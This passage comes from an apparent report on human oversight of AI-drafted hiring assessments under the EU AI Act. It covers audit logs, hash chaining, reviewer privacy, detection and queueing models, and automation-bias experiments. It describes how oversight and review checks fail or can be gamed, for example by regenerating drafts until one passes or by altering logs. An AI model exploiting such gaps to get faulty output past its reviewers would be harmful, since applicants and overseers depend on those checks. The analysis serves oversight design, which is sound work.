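| Final effect | Edited version sent 16:04, applicant invited to interview | Shows whether the correction made any difference |

The record must contain the text of each draft as well as the model and prompt version. A language model can write a different assessment each time it receives the same CV, so an investigator who reruns the system in November may not get the draft the reviewer saw in March. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by then.

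If the audit trail omits discarded drafts, a reviewer who kept regenerating until a draft suited them looks the same as one who accepted the first draft. Discarded drafts are easy to leave out because the software no longer needs them.

The screen field is the hardest to fill in later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the Commission's Futurium forum, Thokozile Phiri imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri argues that six months later, many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what confidence score or other information the clinician saw. Royce Priem replies that such facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless the software records them then. Neither offers data, and Phiri promotes a framework for this kind of record, but the technical point is right.

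A screenshot of every review would show what was displayed, but it would also copy the whole CV into the log. A smaller record would contain the layout version, the warnings displayed and the parts of the CV that the reviewer opened. The provider can then rebuild the screen if it also keeps the old layouts.

Priem goes further and expects the Act to make this kind of reconstruction the real test of oversight. The text does not yet require this, but a court asking whether reviewers could have caught a fault would probably find such a reconstruction very helpful.

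Many simple designs omit the final effect because it happens outside the review tool. Without a record of it, nobody can tell whether the hiring manager received the corrected assessment or had already rejected the applicant based on an earlier one.

### Detecting altered records

After a complaint, an employer or provider may be tempted to alter its logs in its own favour. Hash chaining makes this easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same hash. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash.

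Here are three entries from the payroll review. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, R-14 opens the assessment | none | a41f |
| 2 | 10:09, R-14 escalates it | a41f | 7c20 |
| 3 | 15:34, R-14 approves the edited version | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose an HR manager later changes 10:02 to 9:32 in entry 1 to make the first look seem more thorough. The hash of entry 1 is now 3d88, but entry 2 still contains the original hash, a41f, so anyone who checks the chain can see that something has changed.

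The manager can get around this by recalculating all three hashes. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in b716 instead of e95b, and only someone with an independent copy of e95b would notice. That copy is also needed to detect the deletion of entry 3, because the first two entries still match. A chain entirely within the employer's control is therefore weak evidence against the employer. The software should regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as an outside auditor, though changes made before the hash is sent can still escape detection.

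Even a chain with an outside copy shows only that nobody altered the records afterwards. It can't show that the clock was right, that R-14 was at the keyboard rather than a colleague using the same login, or that the software recorded every event. If the system never logs discarded drafts, the record will be incomplete even when the chain is intact. The ISO/IEC draft describes integrity checking as making sure that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering, but hash chaining mainly helps with tampering.

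### What logs can show about a reviewer

A good log can show whether a reviewer blocked, changed or approved an assessment, how long it was open, and how one reviewer's decisions compare with another's. It can't show whether the reviewer read or understood the assessment.

Recorded review times are better evidence that a review was poor than that it was good. An assessment and CV totalling 1,000 words take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who approves after 12 seconds almost certainly did not read both, but one who approves after 10 minutes may have spent nine of them on something else. Time records have been used to identify cursory reviews in deployments, including at an American health insurer.

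Patterns in the logs are ambiguous too. Suppose two employers each process 1,000 assessments, and reviewers at each override 20, all of them faulty. At the first employer, those were the only faulty assessments. At the second, the system made 100 faulty assessments, so 80 reached the hiring managers. Both logs show an override rate of 2%. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out how many faults the reviewers missed, for example by seeding the queue with known errors.

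Written reasons give a little more insight. A note that the certificate is "under Training, page 3" suggests that the reviewer looked at the CV, whereas "reviewed and approved" would fit any assessment. In the discussion on Futurium, Mototsugu Shiraki proposes recording what the decision was about, what the reviewer was trying to protect, the limits of their authority and how they reached their judgement. This might help in a few difficult cases, but requiring it for every assessment would mean a lot of typing, and reviewers would soon paste in standard answers or have a language model write them.

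*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. An audit that only confirms that every log field has an entry is a checklist, however detailed the log is.

### Applicants' data in the log

A detailed log can easily become a second set of applicant files. It may contain the reason for a career break, such as an illness, and discarded drafts that misdescribed the applicant. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. Applicants can also generally ask for a copy of the data about them, which would probably include the drafts and the reviewer's notes.

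The best way to reduce the problem is for the log to point to the CV instead of copying it. But the reference is useless once the employer deletes the CV. If HR deletes rejected applicants' files after six months and keeps the logs for a year, nobody can check whether an assessment was right during the last six months. The two retention periods therefore need to match, at least for the documents the system read.

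Hash chaining can also conflict with deletion, because removing an applicant's details from an old entry changes its hash and breaks the chain. One solution is to keep the details in a separate file and put only a hash of that file in the chain. HR can then delete the file without breaking the chain. The software should add a long random value to each file before hashing it, and delete that value along with the file. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry like "do not interview", hash it and see whether the hash matches the one in the chain.

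### Reviewers' data in the log

An employer could also use the log, which is meant to protect applicants, to monitor its reviewers. Opening times, decision times and override rates can show how fast each HR officer works, how often they disagree with the system and when they take a break. The employer could then discipline the slowest reviewers, who may well be the most careful.

Using the log to judge reviewers would also make it less reliable. Reviewers who know that managers are watching for short times can leave each assessment open for four minutes while they do something else. If managers instead treat a high override rate as a sign of diligence, reviewers may start changing sound assessments.

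Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at work. It is debatable whether this covers HR reviewers, since they operate the system and it assesses applicants. But data protection and employment law apply to the reviewers' data in any case. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A provider should also be wary of adding AI that scores reviewers' attention, because Annex III includes AI for monitoring and evaluating workers, so the feature could itself be high-risk.

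### Who can see the log, and for how long

Most of these conflicts are easier to manage if different people see different parts of the log. VDE's summary describes rules in the ISO/IEC draft on who may read, write or delete logs. It lists user IDs as data to record only "where privacy permits". Third parties may access the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

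For the recruitment system, a workable arrangement would be:

- Reviewers see their own decisions and the history of the assessment in front of them.
- The HR manager sees totals for the team, such as the override rate for each type of fault, without names.
- An investigator can match a code like R-14 to a person, but only for a specific complaint or fault, and the log records that the investigator did so.
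- The provider gets model versions, check results and reviewer actions, with applicants' and reviewers' names removed.

Removing names may not hide reviewers' identities in a small team. If an employer has only two reviewers and one is on holiday, everyone knows who R-14 is. A written rule against using the log for routine performance reviews would protect reviewers better, but it shouldn't stop the employer from acting on clear evidence that someone approved hundreds of assessments without reading them.

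The law blog datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The employer could keep the full record for six months or until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, whichever is later, and then keep only the totals and anonymous examples of faults. If an applicant complains before then, the employer should suspend deletion of the records for that case and for other assessments from the same model and prompt version.

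## What models of detection and workload predict

The audit trail can show that reviewers rejected or changed 35 assessments on Tuesday, but not how many faulty ones they approved. Simple models can show what affects the number of faulty assessments approved, including factors the employer controls, such as the number of reviewers and the time they have for each assessment. Most of the figures below are invented for the recruitment system, so they show how the parts of a review process affect one another, not how well real reviewers perform.

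### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, which for them include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They analyse this with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect things like a faint tone. A reviewer's decision has four possible results:

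| | Assessment is faulty | Assessment is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer approves | Miss | Correct approval |

Each assessment gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be faulty. Faulty assessments look worse on average, but there is overlap, because a sound assessment of an unusual CV can look odd and a faulty one can read very smoothly. The standard model draws the two sets of impressions as bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. The reviewer objects whenever the impression is worse than some threshold, t, measured from the peak of the curve for sound assessments. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

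- hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5, this gives:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 1.25 | 60% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty assessments from sound ones in all three rows. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. If sensitivity rises to 2.5 and the threshold stays at 1.25, the hit rate rises to 89% and the false-alarm rate stays at 11%.

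The distinction helps in judging an interface. Showing the CV next to the assessment should raise sensitivity, because the reviewer can see what the assessment left out. Requiring a written explanation for rejections but not for approvals probably just raises the threshold for rejecting. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly.

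Unfair outputs are harder to handle in this way. Langer and colleagues point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say whether an objection was a hit or a false alarm.

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. The harm a decision caused strongly affected participants' thresholds for flagging it but only slightly affected their sensitivity. HR reviewers might similarly be quicker to question "do not interview" than "interview", without being much better at spotting which rejections are wrong.

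### Why people miss rare faults

A threshold that works well when half the assessments are faulty produces mostly false alarms when few of them are. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes down should therefore object less readily as faults become rarer. In the bell-curve model, the best threshold is:

t = d′/2 + ln(sound assessments per faulty one ÷ relative cost of a miss) ÷ d′

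The relative cost is how many times worse it is to miss a fault than to reject a sound assessment. If the reviewer treats the two mistakes as equally bad and has a sensitivity of 1.5, the results are:

| Share of assessments that are faulty | Best threshold | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% |
| 14% | 1.96 | 32% |
| 4% | 2.87 | 9% |

So a capable and conscientious reviewer could miss nine faults in ten simply by trying to be right as often as possible. If the reviewer treats a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm, the hit rate at a 4% fault rate goes back up to 57%. Telling reviewers which mistake matters more could therefore considerably change how many faults they catch.

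People seem to behave roughly like this when they search images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants in an early experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also susceptible to this effect.

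*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds were much higher when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Most of the studies set the share of targets between 2% and 5%, close to the 4% in the example below. However, they tested visual search, which is a different task from comparing a CV with an assessment.

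Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because people come to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. HR reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A reviewer who sees few serious faults might then start objecting to awkward phrasing.

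### What a high override rate can mean

Two reviewers check the same 200 assessments, 28 of them faulty, and each overrides 35. One has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a threshold of 1.25, so the 35 overrides include about 17 faulty assessments and 18 sound ones. The other picks 35 at random, about five of them faulty. Both have an override rate of 17.5%, but the first catches more than three times as many faulty assessments.

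An increase in the override rate is just as ambiguous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers and varied how much they saw of the procedure behind a piece of work. When they saw more of it, the share of correct work they rejected rose by 21 percentage points, but they were no better at telling correct work from faulty work. They were already catching nearly all the planted errors, and human overseers may respond differently. Still, an employer that saw only the override rate could easily have mistaken the increase for greater vigilance.

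### How many faults get released

Reviewers can only catch faults that reach them. If they correct everything they catch, then:

faulty outputs released = faulty outputs × (1 − share routed to review × hit rate)

The "share routed to review" is the share of the faulty outputs, not of all outputs. Say the recruitment system writes 1,000 assessments a day, 40 of them faulty. The routing rule sends 200 to reviewers, including 28 of the 40 faulty ones, which is a share of 70%. Reviewers catch 60% of the faults they see:

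- caught: 28 × 0.6 = 16.8
- released: 40 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) = 23.2

More than half of the faulty assessments therefore reach the hiring manager, although the routing rule and the reviewers both seem to perform reasonably well. Twelve of them never enter the queue, so even perfect reviewers could not stop them.

If reviewers check all 1,000 assessments and still catch 60% of the faults, they catch 24 and release 16. But faults would make up only 4% of this queue, compared with 14% of the routed one, so the hit rate may well fall. A reviewer who regards a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm would catch about 60% of the faults in the routed queue but only 26% in the full one. Checking everything would then catch about 10 faults, fewer than with the routing rule. Real reviewers may not adjust this much, especially if they don't know how common faults are. Full review catches more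 faults than routing only if its hit rate stays above 42%.

How well the routing rule picks out faults can matter more than the accuracy of the system itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because the second gave better signals of when it was wrong.

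The formula also assumes that a reviewer who notices a fault corrects it properly. If only 90% of corrections succeed, the example releases 24.9 faulty assessments instead of 23.2. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food assistance programme, varied detection and correction rates separately. When people reviewed only what the AI flagged, lowering either rate from 80% to 60% still left 17 jurisdictions able to reach the target. Better reviewer training would make up for poor flags, or better flags for poor training, only if the change raised the product of the detection and correction rates.

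### Workload and waiting times

At five minutes each, 200 reviews take 16.7 hours. Three reviewers with six productive hours each have 18 hours in total, so they are busy 93% of the time. Reviewing all 1,000 assessments takes 83.3 hours and needs at least 14 reviewers, who would be busy 99% of the time, or 93% if there were 15 of them.

Reviewing the other 800 assessments would take another 66.7 hours. They contain only 12 faults, and at the same hit rate as in the routed queue, reviewers would catch 7.2 of them. That is more than nine hours per fault caught, compared with about one hour in the routed queue.

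A team that is busy 93% of the time sounds efficient, but it has very little room for a burst of applications. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI drafts:

average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × variability × time per review

They treat the team as one fast reviewer, so three people who take five minutes each count as one who takes 1 minute 40 seconds. The variability factor is 0.5 if every review takes exactly the same time, and 1 if the standard deviation of review times equals their average. With a factor of 1 and assessments arriving at random times, the waits are:

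| Reviews per day | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 50% | 1.7 minutes |
| 150 | 69% | 3.8 minutes |
| 200 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| 210 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 216 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Waits rise so steeply because a team can clear the backlog from a burst of reviews only with its spare capacity. An increase from 200 to 210 reviews a day adds 5% to the work but cuts the team's spare capacity from 16 reviews a day to six, and the average wait almost triples.

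Variability in how long tasks take can also cancel out the time AI saves. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and 51 minutes on average with AI. Most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour to review, but 15% contain an error that review misses and that later causes hours of extra work. These long tasks delay the tasks queued behind them, so tasks wait longer with AI unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

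### What congestion does to deadlines and care

A week's sick leave for one of the three reviewers would trouble an HR department far more than an average wait of 21 minutes. The other two can handle 144 assessments a day, so the backlog grows by 56 a day and reaches 280 after five days. When the third reviewer returns, the team can complete only 16 more assessments a day than it receives, so it needs another 17 or 18 working days to catch up.

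The effect on applicants depends on the deadline rule. If the system holds every assessment until someone reviews it, some applicants may miss the interviews. If it releases assessments after 24 hours unless a reviewer objects, it clears the backlog by sending out assessments that no one has read. The overload clause in the draft European standard would need to address problems like this to be of much use.

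*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, requires the wait for a human decision to be short compared with the time available to undo the action. If the queue gets too long for that, the system refuses the action by default. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead caps total review time per period, for example at 100 hours a week. This keeps reviewers from having to rush, but the backlog still grows if the work admitted to the queue keeps exceeding the cap.

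Without such protection, reviewers under pressure are likely to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, reviewers skip any draft whose apparent risk is below a cut-off, and the cut-off rises with congestion. When they made risky drafts more common in one example, the extra work raised the cut-off from about an 11% chance of error to 33%, so reviewers skipped drafts they would previously have checked.

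Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, find a similar pattern for routing rules. The optimal policy in their model sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, and more when the AI becomes less reliable. When workload and unreliability are too high in combination, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. Both models allow more errors in exchange for less delay. Article 14 doesn't name a backlog as a reason for less effective oversight, so an employer that adopted the optimal policy could be taking a legal risk.

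*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how the chance of finding a fault, if one is present, depends on the time spent checking. The chance rises quickly at first and then more slowly, following the curve 1 − e^(−time ÷ average time to find a fault). If five minutes gives a 60% chance, three minutes gives 42% and ten minutes gives 84%.

This makes it possible to compare staffing plans:

| Plan | Reviewers | Time per assessment | Faults caught out of 40 |
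|---|---|---|---|
| Routed queue | 3 | 5 minutes | 16.8 |
| Everything, same team | 3 | 65 seconds | 7.2 |
| Everything, larger team | 14 | 5 minutes | 24 |
| Routed queue, more time | 6 | 10 minutes | 23.5 |

If an employer responded to Article 14 by telling its three reviewers to check everything, they would catch fewer than half as many faults as before, even if they worked without a break. Six reviewers working more slowly through the routed queue would catch almost as many faults as 14 who check everything at the original pace.

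The last row depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers would eventually find every fault. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for faults that no amount of review will reveal. If 30% are of this kind, doubling the time raises the hit rate only to 69%, and the six reviewers catch 19.

A more accurate AI might not reduce the number of released faults either. In Lijo's model, workers who know the true error rate check less as the AI improves, and the share of work released with a fault stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy finish sooner and release more faults. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer by telling it that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they were. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

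### Regenerating a faulty draft

Whether a new draft helps depends on why the old one was faulty. The fault may be random, such as a missed qualification that the system would usually include, or systematic, such as the foreign certificates it missed because of where they appeared in the CV.

In this scenario, reviewers regenerate each of the 16.8 faulty assessments they catch each day until they see a draft they approve. They still catch 60% of faulty drafts and approve every sound one.

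If faults are random, each new draft has a 4% chance of being faulty. The reviewer either misses a new fault (40%) or catches it and tries again (60%), so the chance P that the reviewer eventually approves a faulty draft is 0.04 × (0.4 + 0.6P). This gives P = 1.6%, so about 0.3 of the 16.8 go out with a fault.

For a systematic fault that recurs in 90% of new drafts, P is 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6P), or 78%. About 13 of the 16.8 then go out faulty, which raises the day's total from 23.2 to more than 36, so regenerating undoes most of the reviewers' work. Allowing one new draft and then requiring a manual assessment would cut the 13 to about six.

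These figures are calculated as if the reviewer were seeing the case for the first time with every draft. That is realistic if the new draft goes back into a shared queue, but a reviewer who remembers the missing certificate would probably look for it again. The software could help by showing the reason for the previous rejection next to the new draft.

Asking an AI judge the same question several times has a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions, and that taking more votes from the same judge did not make it usable for the task.

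### Adding a second reviewer

If a second reviewer also catches 60% of faults, independently of the first, the pair miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They catch 23.5 of the 28 faulty assessments in the queue, and the system releases 16.5 faulty assessments instead of 23.2. But if either reviewer can reject an assessment, false alarms also increase. At the earlier 11% rate, the reviewers reject about 34 sound assessments instead of 18.

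Two reviewers are unlikely to miss faults independently, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that 16 of the 28 faults are obvious, with a hit rate of 90%, and 12 are subtle, with a hit rate of 20%. One reviewer still catches 16.8. A second raises the total to 20.2, a gain of 3.4 faults instead of 6.7. If both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing.

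A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case and identified a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. If each relies on the other and catches only 40% of the faults, the pair catch 64%, barely more than one careful reviewer. If each catches less than about 37%, the pair catch fewer than that one reviewer would. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would prevent copying, but each would still know about the other and might still rely on them.

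When faults are rare, a majority vote can miss more of them than a single reviewer would. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed students' judgements of blood cell images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those on average, and the majority view of a group missed even more. Similarly, if three reviewers each independently catch 40% of faults, at least two of them catch a given fault only 35% of the time. Letting any one reviewer hold an assessment avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

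Teamwork does not necessarily solve the problem of rare faults either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve searches for rare targets, including one in which two people searched together. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms.

### Which numbers need measuring

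Some of these results are arithmetic. Reviewers can't catch faults that never reach them, and a backlog grows if more work arrives than they can do. The steep rise in waiting times near full capacity is also quite robust, though the exact waits depend on how irregular the work is.

The hit rates for different thresholds and review times are less certain because they depend on the assumed shapes of the curves. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the exact relationship between error rates and checking time no longer held, but workers who trusted the AI too much were still never slower and never released fewer faults.

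An employer would need its own figures for at least the following:

| Figure | What depends on it | A way to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty assessments per day | The scale of the problem, and how rare faults look to reviewers | Expert check of a random sample of all assessments |
| Share of faults routed to review | The most that reviewers could catch | Expert check of assessments released without review |
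| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Faults released, and applicants affected by wrong objections | Seeded errors and known sound cases, at the normal pace and with faults as rare as usual |
| Arrival and review times | Waits, backlogs and staffing | Audit trail |
| How often a fault recurs | Whether regenerating helps | Repeated drafts from CVs that caused known faults |
| Overlap between reviewers' misses | The value of a second reviewer | Separate reviews of the same seeded errors |

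An ordinary audit trail directly gives only the arrival and review times. To get the rest, someone has to establish which assessments were faulty.

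## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

In the invented recruitment example, reviewers catch 60% of the faulty assessments they see. In real experiments, people mostly catch between about 20% and 75% of errors, depending largely on the task and on what the screen shows. Most of these experiments involve doctors, because medicine has expert reviewers and cases with known answers. Few test how well people check a finished piece of text, as the HR reviewer does.

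### Doctors checking drafted messages

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) on replies to patients is the closest match to the running example. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained in the sent replies.

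On average, the doctors caught about a third of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four. At the doctors' average rate, the HR reviewers would catch about nine of the 28 faulty assessments in their daily queue instead of 17, and the system would release 31 faulty assessments a day instead of 23.

The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. So in roughly another quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft without properly fixing the error. An audit trail would show those cases as modifications, and an employer that treated every edit as proof of careful review would count them as successes.

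The doctors liked the drafts. Afterwards, 90% agreed that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The study was small, covered one hospital system and used only four errors, so a different four might have given quite a different detection rate. It also didn't compare the doctors with colleagues writing their own replies, who make errors too. Doctors who know the patient might also notice errors they would miss in a simulation. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts contained errors, which is a high proportion. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as they do in visual searches, doctors using a more reliable system might catch an even smaller share.

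### Doctors given faulty advice

Other trials test a slightly different task, in which a doctor makes a diagnosis with AI advice available. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

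The doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who got faulty advice on three cases. If the two groups did equally well on the cases where both had sound advice, the second group was right only about 62% of the time on those three.

Some of that gap may not be automation bias. The second group got bad advice on three cases, but it also lacked the good advice that the first group had, and the study would have needed a group without any AI to separate the two effects. Still, the course clearly didn't make the doctors immune to automation bias, which is a problem for anyone who plans to address it mainly through training, as the Spanish guide does.

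*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) takes its evidence on automation bias from an earlier crossover study, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans both with and without AI assistance. The paper reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not of scans, so a group that made very few errors could have the same percentage.

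A larger trial is more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Twelve observations, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. The pathologists may have caught fewer than 90% of the errors, because one who would have made the same mistake alone may not count as harmed. Still, the result suggests that experts who can examine the evidence themselves may resist wrong advice fairly well, even when it is rare.

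### Recruiters given biased recommendations

The experiment closest to Article 14's concern with fundamental rights comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024) tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

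The researchers first had 528 members of the public, the "applicants", do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The HR professionals then chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to. Both groups saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

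One group of professionals had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used these and favoured men and Germans. Both AIs were conventional statistical models, not language models. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning didn't stop this, and participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The JRC concludes in its own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

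Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The override rate can be a misleading measure of human oversight. The generic AI changed the direction of the gender bias even though recruiters rejected some 45% of recommendations, because a small influence repeated over many decisions adds up. An employer who saw that override rate would probably conclude that the recruiters were exercising independent judgement.

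In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, so better interfaces may not help much where the employer's priorities are the problem.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a newer American study, points to much heavier reliance. In the study, 528 people chose among job candidates. According to the University of Washington (2025), each participant saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Some participants received no AI recommendations, some received unbiased ones, and others received ones with varying degrees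 of racial bias.

According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be swayed by them in some circumstances.

The American participants followed the AI much more than the European professionals did. The Americans had no overall preference for either group, so they had little else to help them choose between qualified candidates. The Europeans had definite views about education, income and interviews, and some had received a warning about bias. They also thought they could judge candidates' softer qualities better than an AI could. A recruitment system that writes fluent assessments of closely matched applicants may be closer to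 the American situation, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test of interface changes. The designs made people think before relying on AI by having them decide first, making them wait for the advice, or showing it only on request. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

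More recent evidence suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's answer offers only partial protection. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

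In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%) and abandoned it in the other 17. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so it can't show how much deciding first helped.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may also lead people to ignore good advice as well as bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view, but hardly helped afterwards. Chanda's doctors, however, adopted the AI's correct answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in 2026 compared the two orders more directly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026),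 doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

For the recruitment system, the main drawback of deciding first would be the time it takes. A reviewer who reads the CV and forms a view before opening the assessment has already done much of the work that the system was supposed to save. Participants in the workshops on oversight interfaces worked this way at first and found it inefficient and frustrating. A faster version would show the CV and the assessment together but hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded their own. The assessment might reveal the recommendation, though, and none of these experiments tested such a design.

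A forced delay is easier to build but could take a surprising amount of time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 daily assessments adds 100 minutes a day. The three reviewers already need 16.7 of their 18 productive hours, so their backlog would grow without limit unless they did some of the reading during the wait.

### Explanations and citations

Explaining an AI's answer may not help people catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Later medical studies cited in *AI Consilium* had similar results. In one, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations themselves contained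 errors.

Spitzer and colleagues' experiment shows that the format of AI output matters a great deal. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The first was a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third was one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

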